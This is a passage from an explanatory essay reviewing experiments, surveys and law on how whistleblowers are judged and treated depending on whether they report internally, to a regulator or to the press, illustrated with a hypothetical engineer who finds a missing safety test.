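To check that participants had taken in the endings, the researchers asked how likely the compliance department, the authorities and a newspaper each were to take action. The answers differed between the groups as expected in Study 2, but in Study 3 only one of the three questions gave the expected pattern. The researchers attribute this to a change of wording that made the questions harder to understand.

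This failure probably doesn't explain the low ratings for the doctor who went to the newspaper. Participants who mixed up the endings would have rated all the doctors similarly, which should shrink the gaps. It matters more for the comparison between the compliance department and the authorities. If some participants assumed the hospital would have to inform the authorities anyway, they were in effect judging two versions of the same report, and the true gap could be larger than 0.20 points.

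The character ratings also don't show how participants would have treated Dr Bauer. Both studies included questions about ostracism, but the article reports only the results for motives and character. The ratings don't measure whether participants believed the accusation either, which the story presented as true.

### Other experiments, other judgments

Several other experiments bear on parts of this result, though they don't compare the same three recipients, and some compare speaking up with keeping quiet. Ethical Systems' *Internal Reporting* describes research led by Ned Wellman in which people without a leadership position seemed more hostile and unfriendly if they spoke up about an unethical activity than if they kept quiet. The effect was weaker for leaders, and in one experiment leaders gained esteem by speaking up. These findings can fit with the German ratings, in which the silent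 doctor came last, because people can find someone hostile without thinking they have bad character. Trevino and Victor's peer reporters, for example, were seen as ethical but unlikable. Joan may get a colder reception as a junior engineer than she would as head of the department.

A Norwegian survey supports the finding that people don't much mind a report to a regulator. Skivenes and Trygstad (2013), in *Is the Type of Misconduct Decisive for the Perceived Legitimacy of Whistleblowing?*, surveyed about 1,900 managers in Norwegian municipalities. Half read about a technical services manager who harassed a subordinate, and half about one who took bribes. In both stories a colleague raised the matter internally without success, then reported the harassment to the Labour Inspection Authority or the bribery to the national authority that prosecutes economic crime. Eighty per cent of those who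 read about the harassment found the report to the authority acceptable, as did 82 per cent of those who read about the bribery.

These managers were more forgiving than one might expect of people who run the kind of organisation that regulators investigate. However, they were judging whether the report was acceptable, not whether the colleague was a good person, and it probably helped that the colleague had tried to settle the matter internally. The experiment varied the type of wrongdoing, and the regulator changed with it. It did not include a version in which the colleague went only to a manager or to a newspaper.

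That variation made a difference among the most senior managers, 86 per cent of whom accepted the report about bribery but only 65 per cent the one about harassment. Each group included only about 80 of these managers, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance. Skivenes and Trygstad suggest, as one explanation, that senior managers take a harassment report as a criticism of their own leadership, because the employer is legally responsible for a healthy workplace. If they are right, the same report to a regulator can seem reasonable to most people in an organisation and unreasonable to those who feel accused by it. At Joan's company, those who feel accused could include whoever approved the shipping date.

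How well people know the recipient may also matter. *Whistleblowing in local government* (2016) surveyed 400 politicians and 373 employees in 20 Norwegian municipalities, using short stories to ask whether employees may take wrongdoing to politicians. More contact between politicians and employees was associated with a more positive view of whistleblowing. Perhaps going to a politician seems less drastic to people who talk to politicians every week. But the researchers didn't assign anyone to meet a politician, so it may also be that municipalities with an open culture have both more contact and more tolerance of whistleblowing.

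### Belief may follow different rules

When a whistleblower goes to a newspaper, her colleagues' opinion of her character may matter less than whether readers believe her, which may depend on their politics. *Examining Audience Trust of Official Source and Whistleblower Information Disclosure* tested this online with a news story in which the information came from either an official source or a whistleblower, who could be a man or a woman. In the preliminary findings, people who called themselves conservatives trusted whistleblowers more than official sources, while liberals trusted official sources more. Every participant read a news story, so the experiment doesn't show whether a press disclosure is more or less believable than a report to a regulator. It does suggest that a whistleblower who goes public may gain trust with some readers and lose it with others, for reasons that have little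 to do with the evidence.

There is an argument that the riskiest route should make a claim more believable when it concerns a secret the public can't check. Joseph (2018), in *National Security Whistleblowing*, registered a plan for an experiment based on this idea, but the registration contains no results. Suppose that a liar who invents a scandal gains 3 units of benefit from the attention, while an honest whistleblower gains the same 3 units plus 4 for stopping a real abuse. If leaking carries an expected punishment of 5 units, only the honest person comes forward, so people who know about the punishment have a reason to believe whoever speaks up. If the expected punishment were 8 units, the honest person would keep quiet too.

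Joseph planned to test this on 300 American adults recruited online. Some would read about leakers who went to prison, some about leakers who escaped punishment, and others would get no information about leakers' fates. All would then use a slider from 0 to 100 to estimate what percentage of whistleblowers tell the truth. This measures belief much more directly than a character rating does, and researchers could easily combine it with the four endings of the German story.

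Joseph predicted that people who had read about the prison sentences would trust whistleblowers more. If this is right, going to a newspaper could make Joan's claim more convincing to the same people who think less of her for it. But Joseph expected the effect to be greatest among people who believe whistleblowers have little to gain from public attention. In the German study, participants rated a doctor who went to the newspaper about one point higher on self-interest than one who went to the authorities. Observers who think Joan wants to be famous will be less impressed by the risk she is taking.

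## How employers and colleagues treat people who report inside and outside

The British charity Public Concern at Work, now called Protect, has run a free advice line since 1993 for workers worried about wrongdoing. Its advisers write down whom each caller has told, in what order, and how managers and colleagues reacted. For *Whistleblowing: The Inside Story* (2013), the charity and the University of Greenwich coded 1,000 of these files from calls made between August 2009 and December 2010. In 868 of them, the caller had already raised the concern, and the researchers traced up to four attempts per caller.

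### Where real whistleblowers went

| Recipient (number of callers) | First attempt | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The suspected wrongdoer | 61 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Line manager | 447 | 68 | 5 | 0 |
| Higher manager | 195 | 159 | 22 | 2 |
| Compliance, audit or hotline | 37 | 48 | 20 | 2 |
| Formal grievance procedure | 37 | 68 | 36 | 6 |
| Trade union | 15 | 19 | 6 | 1 |
| Regulator | 31 | 54 | 29 | 4 |
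| Police, MP or other independent body | 22 | 52 | 19 | 4 |
| Media | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Other or unknown | 19 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 868 | 483 | 141 | 22 |

The callers made 1,514 attempts to report, and 81 per cent of them were internal. Regulators received 118 and the media 10. Even at the third attempt, 60 per cent of those still trying reported internally, though the share who chose a regulator rose from 4 per cent at the first attempt to 21 per cent at the third. Vandekerckhove and Phillips (2017) reanalysed the same files in *Whistleblowing as a protracted process* and suggest that people look for a more independent recipient each time. On this view, someone who writes to a regulator is often taking the next step after a manager has failed to act. The most common route that ended with a regulator had two steps, a report to a line manager and then one to the regulator.

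Two of the four callers who went straight to the media were executives, although only 22 of the 868 callers were. An executive who suspects the rest of top management may have nobody inside to tell.

Press disclosures were just as rare in a much larger survey, *Clean as a whistle* (Brown, 2019), which covered 17,778 people in 46 organisations in Australia and New Zealand. Among the roughly 4,300 who had reported wrongdoing and described their route, 72 per cent had reported only inside their organisation, 26 per cent both inside and outside, and 2 per cent only outside. Sixteen per cent had gone to a regulator at some stage. Only 37 people, under 1 per cent, had ever gone to a journalist, a media organisation or a public website.

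Griffith University (2019), which led the project, announced that these few went to the media only after trying internal or regulatory channels. The report says only that "the vast bulk" of people who go public have first reported internally. It classes 20 per cent of people who reported wrongdoing as having gone "public", but nearly all of them had told a union or professional body. The organisations that took part were probably more interested in whistleblowing than most, so outside reports may be more common elsewhere.

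### What managers did after each attempt

In their 2013 *Submission to the Call for Evidence on The Whistleblowing Framework*, Vandekerckhove and James used the 868 British cases to examine whether regulators are better recipients than others. They sorted recipients into three groups, which were internal, regulator and other outside. The last group includes unions, police, MPs, charities and others. Only four of its 60 first attempts went to the press, so the comparison provides almost no evidence about press disclosures.

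The table gives the percentage of callers who met with each response. "Formal punishment" includes demotion, suspension and disciplinary action, but not dismissal.

| Attempt and recipient | Callers | Formal punishment by managers | Dismissal | Bullying or shunning by colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First: internal | 709 | 12 | 9 | 15 |
| First: regulator | 29 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| First: other outside | 52 | 21 | 10 | 4 |
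| Second: internal | 322 | 15 | 12 | 9 |
| Second: regulator | 44 | 16 | 5 | 2 |
| Second: other outside | 66 | 20 | 11 | 6 |
| Third: internal | 84 | 14 | 20 | 3 |
| Third: regulator | 29 | 21 | 14 | 0 |
| Third: other outside | 28 | 14 | 14 | 4 |

Most callers noticed no change in how managers treated them, whatever route they took. After a first attempt, this was true of 62 per cent of those who had reported internally and 83 per cent of those who had gone to a regulator.

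Vandekerckhove and James concluded that reporting to a regulator is generally safer. Dismissal was less common after regulator reports than after internal ones at every attempt, but the numbers are small. None of the 29 people who went first to a regulator was dismissed. If they had been dismissed as often as people who first reported internally, we would expect two or three dismissals, with about a 7 per cent chance of seeing none. Over all three attempts, dismissal followed 6 of 102 regulator reports and 120 of 1,115 internal ones. Formal punishment short of dismissal was at least as common after a regulator report as after an internal one, and it was more common at the third attempt.

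The two 2013 publications also differ on what happened to people who went to a regulator first. The percentages in *The Inside Story* are consistent with seven people suffering reprisals, all of which were either informal or involved blocking resources such as email or training. The submission records five people who suffered reprisals, three of whom were formally punished. Neither publication records a dismissal. When Vandekerckhove and Phillips later tested the responses statistically, they found no convincing evidence that going to a regulator led to different treatment from going to anyone else.

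Reporting to a regulator might look safer than it is because advisers recorded only what had happened by the time of the call, when some managers may not yet have known that anyone had contacted a regulator. If a worker writes to the medical device regulator on Monday and calls the advice line on Thursday, her file will show no reprisals, even if her managers identify her and retaliate when inspectors arrive in the spring. The charity learned the final outcome in only 62 of the 1,000 cases.

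Managers were also less likely than unskilled workers to go to a regulator first (about 3 per cent, compared with 7 per cent). Among callers who described a response from their employer, 35 per cent of managers had lost their jobs after the first attempt, compared with 23 per cent of unskilled workers. Part of the regulators' apparent advantage may therefore come from the smaller share of managers among the people who used them.

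The evidence is stronger that regulators are more likely than employers to act. After a first attempt, 10 per cent of callers who had reported internally said somebody was seriously investigating the wrongdoing or had stopped it, compared with 32 per cent of those who had told a regulator. At the second and third attempts, the internal figure stayed at about 10 per cent, while the figure for regulators rose to 35 and 41 per cent. These figures mostly reflect callers' judgments about investigations still under way. Only two callers said a report to a regulator had already stopped the wrongdoing.

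Regulators probably did better than these figures suggest. The submission says that nothing happened after 20 of the 31 first reports to a regulator. Vandekerckhove and Phillips had information on the outcome of only 19 of those reports, and nothing had happened after eight of them. Adding the 12 reports with unknown outcomes to those eight gives 20, so the submission seems to have counted unknown outcomes as "nothing is done". Among the 19 known cases, ten callers had confidence in the investigation. The same correction raises the figures for internal reports much less. Of the 349 callers who had told a line manager first and knew what had happened, only 11 per cent reported a serious investigation or an end to the wrongdoing.

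### What colleagues did

Public Concern at Work recorded colleagues' reactions separately from managers'. Eighty per cent of the callers mentioned no particular response from colleagues. When colleagues did respond, they almost never offered support. Some bullied, harassed or shunned the whistleblower, and others made a formal complaint against them.

Shunning and bullying were most common after internal reports. They followed 15 per cent of first internal reports but none of the 29 first reports to a regulator, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance. Internal reports do less to threaten colleagues' jobs, but colleagues can only shun a whistleblower they know about. An internal complaint is often about someone the whistleblower works with, who may learn of it within days, whereas a letter to a regulator may stay secret for months.

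In the German experiments, people who imagined being colleagues thought much worse of a doctor who told a newspaper than of one who told the compliance department. So few callers to the advice line had gone to the press that their cases can't show whether real colleagues also treat people who do so worse than those who report internally.

Among people who kept reporting internally, the share whom colleagues bullied or shunned fell from 15 to 9 to 3 per cent over three attempts, while the share whom managers dismissed rose from 9 to 12 to 20 per cent. Colleagues may get used to a whistleblower, or people who are badly hurt by shunning may stop reporting. Colleagues also have less opportunity to shun someone who is away from work, and of the 1,000 callers, 132 were on sick leave and others had resigned or lost their jobs.

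The Australian and New Zealand survey also suggests that managers treat people who report wrongdoing worse than colleagues do. Forty-two per cent of those who had reported wrongdoing said that managers or colleagues had treated them badly as a result. Very few knew of any attempt by their employer to assess the risks to them. On a scale from 1 (very badly) to 5 (very well), where 3 is neither well nor badly, those who knew of no such attempt rated their treatment by managers at 2.5 and by colleagues at 3.3.

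Brown also reports a regression, based on the answers of about 2,370 people who had reported wrongdoing, that estimates how closely each of several factors is associated with bad treatment when the others are held constant. The seniority of the accused had a coefficient of 0.25 for bad treatment by managers but only 0.01 for bad treatment by colleagues, where zero means no association. The number of people involved in the wrongdoing had a coefficient of 0.07 for managers and 0.16 for colleagues. Managers seem to react more to how senior the accused are, and colleagues to how many people are involved.

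Colleagues were also kinder to people whose job included reporting wrongdoing, such as auditors, but managers were not. If Joan were the company's safety auditor, a fellow engineer might forgive her more easily, but the manager who approved the shipping date probably would not. The factors studied, which did not include the route of the report, together explained 23 per cent of the variation in how managers treated people and 6 per cent of the variation in how colleagues did, so most of what makes colleagues treat a whistleblower badly remains unexplained.

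### Does going outside bring more punishment?

In several studies, whistleblowers who reported outside their organization faced more retaliation than those who reported inside it. Dworkin and Baucus (1998) compared 33 legal cases in which employers had wrongfully fired someone for whistleblowing. Those who had gone outside suffered more extensive retaliation, but their employers tended to fire them after a while, whereas people who had reported internally tended to lose their jobs at once. Since everyone in the sample had been fired, the study can't show whether going outside makes dismissal more likely.

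Rothschild and Miethe (1999) recruited participants through a support group that about 1,000 whistleblowers had asked for advice. India Environment Portal's *Whistleblowing is bound to increase*, an interview about what appears to be the same project, gives figures for 394 whistleblowers. Employers had fired or forced out 69 per cent of those who reported internally and 84 per cent of those who went outside (an odds ratio of about 2.4). But people whose employers thank them and fix the problem rarely need a support group, so both percentages are far too high for whistleblowers in general. The gap between them is also unreliable, because internal and outside whistleblowers may have had different reasons for contacting the group.

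The broadest of the older studies, *Whistleblowing in Organizations* (Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran, 2005), is a meta-analysis that combines 193 correlations from earlier research, covering 26 samples and 18,781 people. External whistleblowing was correlated with more retaliation, although any single correlation in such a meta-analysis rests on only some of the samples. A correlation also can't show whether the retaliation came before or after the whistleblower went outside. The paper concluded that the circumstances in which people report might be the best predictors of retaliation.

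In the Australian and New Zealand survey, people who had reported outside their organisation suffered at least a third more repercussions than those who had reported only internally. These repercussions included stress and isolation as well as deliberate punishment. Brown says the difference could be because they went outside, because they were already being mistreated, or both. "Outside" here includes unions and professional bodies, so the figure doesn't measure what happens specifically to people who go to a regulator or a newspaper.

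More recent American figures seem to show the opposite. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Vast Majority of Corporate Whistleblower Retaliation Cases Stem from Internal Disclosures* (2024) describes a working paper in which Stephen Kohn, a founding partner of that law firm, and colleagues examined eight years of retaliation cases under the Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank Acts, two laws that protect corporate whistleblowers. According to NYU's *Empirical Data Supports Efforts to Reform Internal Corporate Whistleblower Protections*, 91 per cent of 102 cases involved people who had reported only internally, 5 per cent only to the government, and 4 per cent to both. The researchers classed 19 cases as meritorious, and 18 of those involved people who had reported only internally.

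Kohn's firm represents whistleblowers and wants stronger protection for internal reports, but the bigger problem is that the figures have no denominator. Most retaliation cases would involve internal reports even if every route were equally risky, because most whistleblowers report internally. The risk for people who went outside, relative to those who stayed inside, is:

relative risk = (9 / share of all whistleblowers who went outside) ÷ (91 / share who stayed inside)

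An earlier Australian survey that Vandekerckhove and James cite found that 90 per cent of whistleblowers had stayed inside. With that figure, the relative risk is 0.9, so the route makes almost no difference. With the 72 per cent that Brown found, it is about 0.25, and going outside looks about a quarter as risky as staying inside. If 95 per cent of the relevant American employees had stayed inside, it would be about 1.9, and going outside would look nearly twice as risky. The case files are equally consistent with all three percentages. They also leave out everyone who suffered retaliation but never brought a case.

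### Why these comparisons don't isolate the route

People who report outside have often been in trouble at work for some time. In the British files, the share of internal reporters whom managers dismissed more than doubled between the first and third attempts. Someone who writes to a regulator after two failed internal reports would therefore have faced a higher risk of dismissal than at their first attempt even if they had reported internally again. For this reason, it is fairer to compare people at the same attempt than to compare everyone who reported outside with everyone who didn't. At the third attempt, managers dismissed 14 per cent of those who told a regulator and 20 per cent of those who reported internally.

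Retaliation can also be the reason for going outside. *Antecedents and Outcomes of Retaliation Against Whistleblowers* used data from military and civilian employees of a large American base. Women who had suffered retaliation were more likely to decide to report again through an outside channel, but men were not. For some of these women, the retaliation that a survey would associate with outside reporting may have happened before they went outside.

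Rodney Smith, an Australian political scientist whose work Vandekerckhove and Phillips summarise, distinguishes people who first report outside their organisation from those who go outside later. Managers may punish the first group for bypassing the usual channels. When someone goes outside later, the internal process has usually gone badly wrong already, and any further punishment may simply continue what managers had begun. Only the punishment of the first group would be an effect of the route. That group is also much smaller. In the Australian and New Zealand survey, 2 per cent of people who reported wrongdoing did so only outside.

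Surveys of whistleblowers who suffered badly can exaggerate how long whistleblowers usually persist. Kenny, Fotaki and Bushnell, in *Post-disclosure Survival Strategies*, surveyed 92 whistleblowers who had left their roles because of what they disclosed. Ninety per cent had tried to raise their concerns more than twice, compared with 16 per cent of the British callers who had raised a concern. Such a sample consists mostly of people whose disputes were long and ended badly, and who therefore had more time to try several routes.

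More serious wrongdoing can lead both to outside reports and to harsher punishment. The outside whistleblowers in Dworkin and Baucus's 33 cases had stronger evidence of wrongdoing than the internal ones, which may have made them more of a threat. The British researchers didn't record how serious the wrongdoing was, so they couldn't check whether people took worse problems to regulators. If Joan's chief executive had ordered the company to skip the alarm test, she would have more reason to report outside than if a junior engineer had forgotten it. She would also have more reason to fear for her job, whichever route she took.

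The employer matters at least as much as the route. ECI's *Increasing Employee Reporting Free From Retaliation* (2015) cites an American survey in which 4 per cent of people who reported misconduct suffered retaliation at companies with the most effective ethics and compliance programmes, compared with 53 per cent at companies without effective ones. A hypothetical example shows how this can distort comparisons between routes. Two companies, one of each kind, have 100 whistleblowers each, and these retaliation rates apply whichever route people take. At the first, 95 people report internally and five go outside. At the second, where fewer people trust their managers, 60 report internally and 40 go outside. Across both companies, 23 per cent of internal whistleblowers and 48 per cent of outside ones suffer retaliation, so outside reporting looks twice as dangerous even though the route makes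 no difference at either company.

Managers may also work out who made an anonymous report. *Whistle-blowers face retaliation* describes a survey of 490 internal auditors who had reported misconduct, of whom about 8 per cent said they suffered retaliation. People who reported anonymously seemed more likely to suffer it, if managers later identified them, than people who had complained openly. Outside whistleblowers are especially easy to identify if they have already complained inside. Most of the British callers who used a compliance office or hotline had already told a manager, so a promise of confidentiality could no longer keep their names from everyone. If Joan asks around about the missing test data, complains to her manager and then talks to a newspaper anonymously, her manager will have a good idea who the source is when the article appears.

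## Whether reporting inside first earns credit

Many business ethicists think Joan should complain to her manager before she talks to a newspaper, even if that makes her easier to identify. The Britons who told pollsters that the media should be a last resort presumably agree. Reporting inside first might earn her some credit. If the newspaper reports that she went to the compliance office in March, heard nothing for three months and only then called a reporter, readers and colleagues may think better of her than if she had called on the day she found the empty file, even though her evidence is the same.

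### Why ethicists ask for an internal report first

Richard De George, an American business ethicist, wrote a rule of thumb for engineers and other workers in large corporations who know that a product is unsafe. *DeGeorge's Conditions* (Lee, 2006) quotes a version in which they may go public if the product will do serious harm, they have told their superiors and, if their superiors did not resolve the problem, they have exhausted the channels inside the company, including the board of directors. They have a duty to go public only if they also have documents that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer and strong evidence that publicity will prevent the harm. A later version, which TU Delft teaches, also covers an organisation's policies and harm to bystanders.

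Under this rule, Joan would have to go to her manager, the compliance office and the board before she called a reporter. If all of them failed her, she would be allowed to go public but probably not obliged to, because she could hardly show in advance that an article would get the pumps tested. The rule gives the internal attempt so much weight that someone with strong proof may not speak until she has been to the board, though modest evidence is enough once she has.

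One reason for the rule is that Joan may be wrong. Delmas (2015) notes in *The Ethics of Government Whistleblowing* that the philosopher Sissela Bok described whistleblowing as dissent that includes an accusation, and a newspaper can't easily take an accusation back. Perhaps an outside laboratory ran the alarm test and filed the data under another name. The compliance office could find that out in an afternoon, and nobody outside the company would hear of the accusation. After a newspaper story, people would remember the engineer who signed the certificate as the one who faked a safety test, even if the data turned up the next day.

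An internal report can also spare innocent colleagues the losses a newspaper story might bring. Patients are just as safe if the company repairs the alarms and tells the hospitals that already own the pumps. Hersh's literature review, *Whistleblowers* (2001), adds that organisations generally gain by encouraging internal reports and correcting abuses themselves.

Some writers base the rule on loyalty to the employer, which is a weaker foundation. *Whistleblowing and Employee Loyalty* (Purdy, 2019) summarises a dispute between Ronald Duska and Robert Larmer. Duska argued that nobody can be loyal or disloyal to a company, because the company wants profit, the employee wants money and a career, and neither owes the other any sacrifice. Larmer replied that whistleblowing can serve the employer, since it deters wrongdoing and eventually protects the company's reputation. Even if Duska is right,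 Joan may owe the colleague at the next bench some consideration that she does not owe the company.

An internal report helps Joan's reputation mainly because it is evidence of good faith. It brings no publicity, and it exposes her to the people who can punish her. Kumar and Santoro, in *A Justification of Whistleblowing*, propose a "harm test" along these lines, which a whistleblower passes if she expects to risk more harm to herself than she stands to gain. Her motives need not be pure, so Joan could pass even if she were angry with her manager. But the test depends on her own estimates, which observers have to guess from what she did.

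Kumar and Santoro also describe a whistleblower who reports a corruption ring to an internal committee that is complicit in it. Someone who knew the report was unlikely to achieve anything and made it anyway would be acting nobly but taking an unreasonable risk. An internal report can be very good evidence of sincerity because it was unlikely to work, but we should hesitate to demand such reports.

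### When the first report warns the wrongdoer

Brian Martin, a former president of the support group Whistleblowers Australia, has talked with hundreds of whistleblowers and thinks that most people should not report openly. In *Don't blow the whistle!* (Martin, 2025), he points out that an employee who speaks up alerts the wrongdoers, who can then destroy evidence, prepare cover stories and attack the employee. At Joan's company, somebody could invent test results and backdate them. If a reporter asked about the alarm a month later, the company would produce a complete file, and Joan would seem to have made the story up.

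Hersh reports a similar warning from Bok, that open-door policies, which encourage staff to bring concerns to management, can become traps if those in charge planned the abuse. An employee may not know who planned it. Some callers to the British advice line had first taken their concern to the person they suspected.

Martin's main example is Richard Boyle, who worked at the Australian Tax Office and objected to debt-recovery practices that were crippling small businesses. Boyle reported the practices internally, then to the tax ombudsman, and went to the media when neither acted. The practices stopped after the media coverage, but Boyle lost his job and faced criminal charges. In 2023 a judge ruled that the whistleblower law protected the disclosure but not collecting information beforehand.

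That ruling is a serious problem for anyone who tries to follow the approved order. Advisers regularly tell whistleblowers to collect plenty of evidence before they speak up, because they may lose access to it afterwards. Under the ruling, Boyle could be prosecuted for doing this, even though he had told the right people in the right order.

Martin asks why nearly all whistleblower laws require or encourage an internal report first if publicity is what brings change. He answers that the laws are designed to control whistleblowers, but his evidence doesn't establish this. As he acknowledges, the people who contact Whistleblowers Australia are not a fair sample, so he will rarely hear of a company that quietly ran the missing test after an internal report. He is also writing about serious wrongdoing that involves senior managers, where an internal report is least likely to work. Most of his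 objections apply if the chief executive ordered staff to skip Joan's test, but most don't if a junior engineer forgot it.

Cases from the American government are mixed. Peter Buxtun, a Public Health Service employee, filed two official protests about the Tuskegee syphilis experiment before he leaked the story to the *Washington Star*, and nobody sued him for the leak. But the FBI harassed four National Security Agency whistleblowers who, by Delmas's account, had used only internal and lawful channels. Delmas concludes that people who leak classified information in a democracy should try lawful means first, unless those would be useless.

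Others who favour reporting internally first allow similar exceptions. Larmer made exceptions for immediate danger and for cases where an internal report would let the employer remove or cover up evidence. Tom Devine, an American lawyer for whistleblowers, told Canadian MPs that people need a right to go public when there is a conflict of interest or obstruction of justice inside the institution (openparliament.ca). He also thought it essential to make internal reporting safe, because nearly everyone starts there. Martin and those who favour reporting internally first therefore disagree more about how common the exceptions are than about which cases qualify.

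These exceptions don't help Joan much with people who can't tell whether one applies to her. She may have avoided the compliance office because its head had approved the shipping date, or because she couldn't be bothered, and a newspaper reader sees the same article either way.

Anonymity makes it even harder for a whistleblower to get credit for an earlier internal report, because evidence of that report could reveal who she is. If a newspaper prints that its source complained to the compliance office in March, the company could identify her by checking who complained that month. Kumar and Santoro report that De George, Terrance McConnell and Rahul Sagar accept only open disclosures that follow an internal attempt, whereas Frederick Elliston defended a right to anonymity. Sagar argues that officials who leak should identify themselves so that the public can examine their motives.

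### What observers can infer from the order

An invented example shows how much an observer who knows nothing else about a whistleblower could learn from the order of their reports. Suppose that half of whistleblowers act in good faith. Of these, 80 per cent report inside first, compared with 40 per cent of the rest, who may want attention or revenge. Everyone who doesn't report inside first goes straight to the press.

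Out of 200 whistleblowers, 120 then report inside first, and 80 of those act in good faith, or 67 per cent. The other 80 go direct to the press, and only 20 of those act in good faith, or 25 per cent. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer:

P(good faith | direct to press) = (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.25

An observer who started with even odds that a whistleblower acted in good faith should therefore become quite suspicious if that person went straight to a newspaper. But this conclusion depends on why good-faith whistleblowers would avoid the internal channel. If observers know the channel is unsafe, so that only 50 per cent of good-faith whistleblowers use it, the chance that someone who went straight to the press acted in good faith rises to about 45 per cent. The table shows this and two other variations.

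| Invented situation | Good-faith whistleblowers who report inside first (%) | Others who report inside first (%) | Chance of good faith after an internal report (%) | Chance of good faith after going direct to press (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal channel seems safe | 80 | 40 | 67 | 25 |
| Observers know it is unsafe | 50 | 40 | 56 | 45 |
| Observers know it is very unsafe | 30 | 40 | 43 | 54 |
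| Others learn to report inside first for show | 80 | 70 | 53 | 40 |

In the third row, going directly to the press is a better sign of good faith than reporting inside first. This happens whenever good-faith whistleblowers are less likely than the others to report inside, as could be true at a company where only people with powerful friends dare to complain.

The last row shows what may happen if reporting internally first becomes well known as a way to look respectable. Someone who wants revenge could send the compliance office a two-line email on Monday and call a newspaper on Friday. Observers would then have to judge whether the internal report was a serious attempt, for instance by checking whether the person supplied documents and gave the company time to answer.

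The second row assumes that the danger deters only people acting in good faith. If it deterred other people in the same proportion, 25 per cent of them would report inside instead of 40 per cent. The chance of good faith would then be 40 per cent after going directly to the press and would stay at 67 per cent after an internal report. An unsafe channel is still a partial excuse for going directly to the press, but a weaker one if everyone is afraid of the channel.

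These calculations use what observers believe about the channel, which may be wrong. Joan's colleagues may remember what happened to the last person who called the staff hotline. A newspaper reader is more likely to have seen the company's statement that it welcomes concerns. On this point, colleagues have better reason than readers to excuse her for going straight to the press, although they also have more to lose from the article. The reporter could narrow this difference by describing what happened to the previous caller.

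Sincere people also make mistakes, so good faith doesn't make a claim true. But an earlier internal report can make the claim itself more believable. If the test data existed, the compliance office could have shown them to Joan in March, and she would probably have had no story to take to a newspaper in June. An accusation the company has had three months to disprove is stronger than one it first heard from a reporter, but only if somebody there looked for the data.

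### What experiments have tested

In *Public Perceptions of Whistleblowing*, Heumann, Friedes and colleagues (2016) combined a poll of one American state with a laboratory experiment built around a multistage scenario about an employee's protest. They measured how far respondents supported the employee's actions and whether they would call the employee a whistleblower. They randomly varied the employee's gender, the kind of action the employee protested against, and whether the employer was public or private. None of these details significantly affected either measure.

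Respondents were, however, less likely to call the employee a whistleblower when self-interest seemed to taint the employee's motives. In the German study of Dr Bauer, by contrast, suspected self-interest had almost no separate effect on ratings of character. The two results are compatible, because people may reserve the word "whistleblower" for someone who acts for others and still not think that everyone else has a bad character. If an internal report makes Joan look less self-interested, the American result suggests that more people would call her a whistleblower.

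The experiment by Heumann and colleagues can't show whether reporting internally first earns a whistleblower credit, because it didn't randomly vary whether the employee had done so. A scenario with several stages can record how support changes as a protest goes on, but by the later stages respondents also know more about how the employer reacted and how far the employee is prepared to go. If support fell when an employee went to the press, the cause could be the press disclosure itself, the length of the dispute or the employee's persistence.

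The other experiments don't settle this either. The Norwegian managers all read about a colleague who had already tried reporting internally, and the German participants read nothing about any earlier attempt. None of these studies randomly assigned participants to read either that the whistleblower had reported internally first or that she had not. Such a study may exist, but none has turned up.

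Such an experiment would be cheap. Half the participants would read that Dr Bauer went straight to the newspaper, and half that Dr Bauer told the compliance department, waited three months without an answer, and then went to the same newspaper. Suppose the earlier attempt recovered 0.4 of the 1.24 points that the doctor lost in the German study by choosing the newspaper over the compliance department. A common rule for the number of people needed in each group, if researchers want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference, is:

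n ≈ 16 × SD² / difference² = 16 × 1.01² / 0.4² ≈ 102

The German researchers had about 185 people per ending, which was enough to test this. A further pair of stories could say that the head of the compliance department was a close friend of the doctor who faked the bills. If participants reason like the observers in the invented example, they should then judge Dr Bauer less harshly for skipping the compliance department.

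### How the law orders the routes

Legislators could not wait for better evidence about how people judge whistleblowers who go to the press before deciding when to allow it. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), or Whistleblower Directive, protects people who report breaches of EU law in listed areas, including product safety, if they have reasonable grounds to believe their information is true. Member states must encourage them to report internally first, but only where the organisation can deal with the breach effectively and the person sees no risk of retaliation. The Council of the EU (2019) explained this preference by saying that internal reports help to resolve risks to the public early and effectively. Internal reporting is not required, so Joan could write to the regulator without telling her company and still be protected.

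The directive is stricter about the press. Article 15, on public disclosures, protects someone who has already reported to the authorities, with or without an internal report first, and has seen no appropriate action within the time allowed. If Joan told the compliance office, heard nothing and then called a newspaper, most people would probably say that she had tried the proper channel. But this part of Article 15 would not protect her, because she had not reported to the authorities.

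Someone who reports to the company and then to an authority could wait between six and nine months before going public. The company has seven days to acknowledge the report and then up to three months to give feedback. The authority has three months, or six in justified cases.

Article 15 therefore has exceptions for people who can't reasonably wait. They may go public at once if they have reasonable grounds to believe that there may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as an emergency or a risk of irreversible damage. They may also go public at once if reporting to the authorities would carry a risk of retaliation or have little prospect of success, for example because someone may destroy the evidence or the authority is colluding with the wrongdoer. Both of Larmer's exceptions appear there in some form.

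*The Response to Whistleblowing by Regulators* (Savage and Hyde, 2014) calls the British regime under the *Employment Rights Act 1996* "stepped". A worker who tells her employer needs only a reasonable belief that the disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show a listed kind of wrongdoing or danger, such as a threat to someone's health or safety. If she tells a regulator on the government's list, she must also reasonably believe that the matter is within its remit and that her allegation is substantially true. If she goes to the press, she must reasonably believe that the allegation is substantially true, must not be acting for personal gain, and must show that going to the press was reasonable in all the circumstances. She must normally also meet one of several other conditions, such as having already told her employer or the regulator.

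The table shows whether each situation alone would meet the additional conditions for a press disclosure in the two systems. The disclosure must still meet the general requirements about truth and, in Britain, those about personal gain and reasonableness.

| Joan's situation | EU directive | British Act |
|---|---|---|
| She told the company, which did nothing | No | Yes |
| She told the regulator, which took no appropriate action in time | Yes | Yes |
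| She reasonably expects punishment if she tells the regulator | Yes | Yes |
| She fears that the company would destroy evidence if she told it | Only if the regulator would then have little prospect of dealing with the problem | Only if no listed regulator covers the matter |
| She reasonably believes that patients are in imminent danger | Yes | Only if the failure is exceptionally serious |

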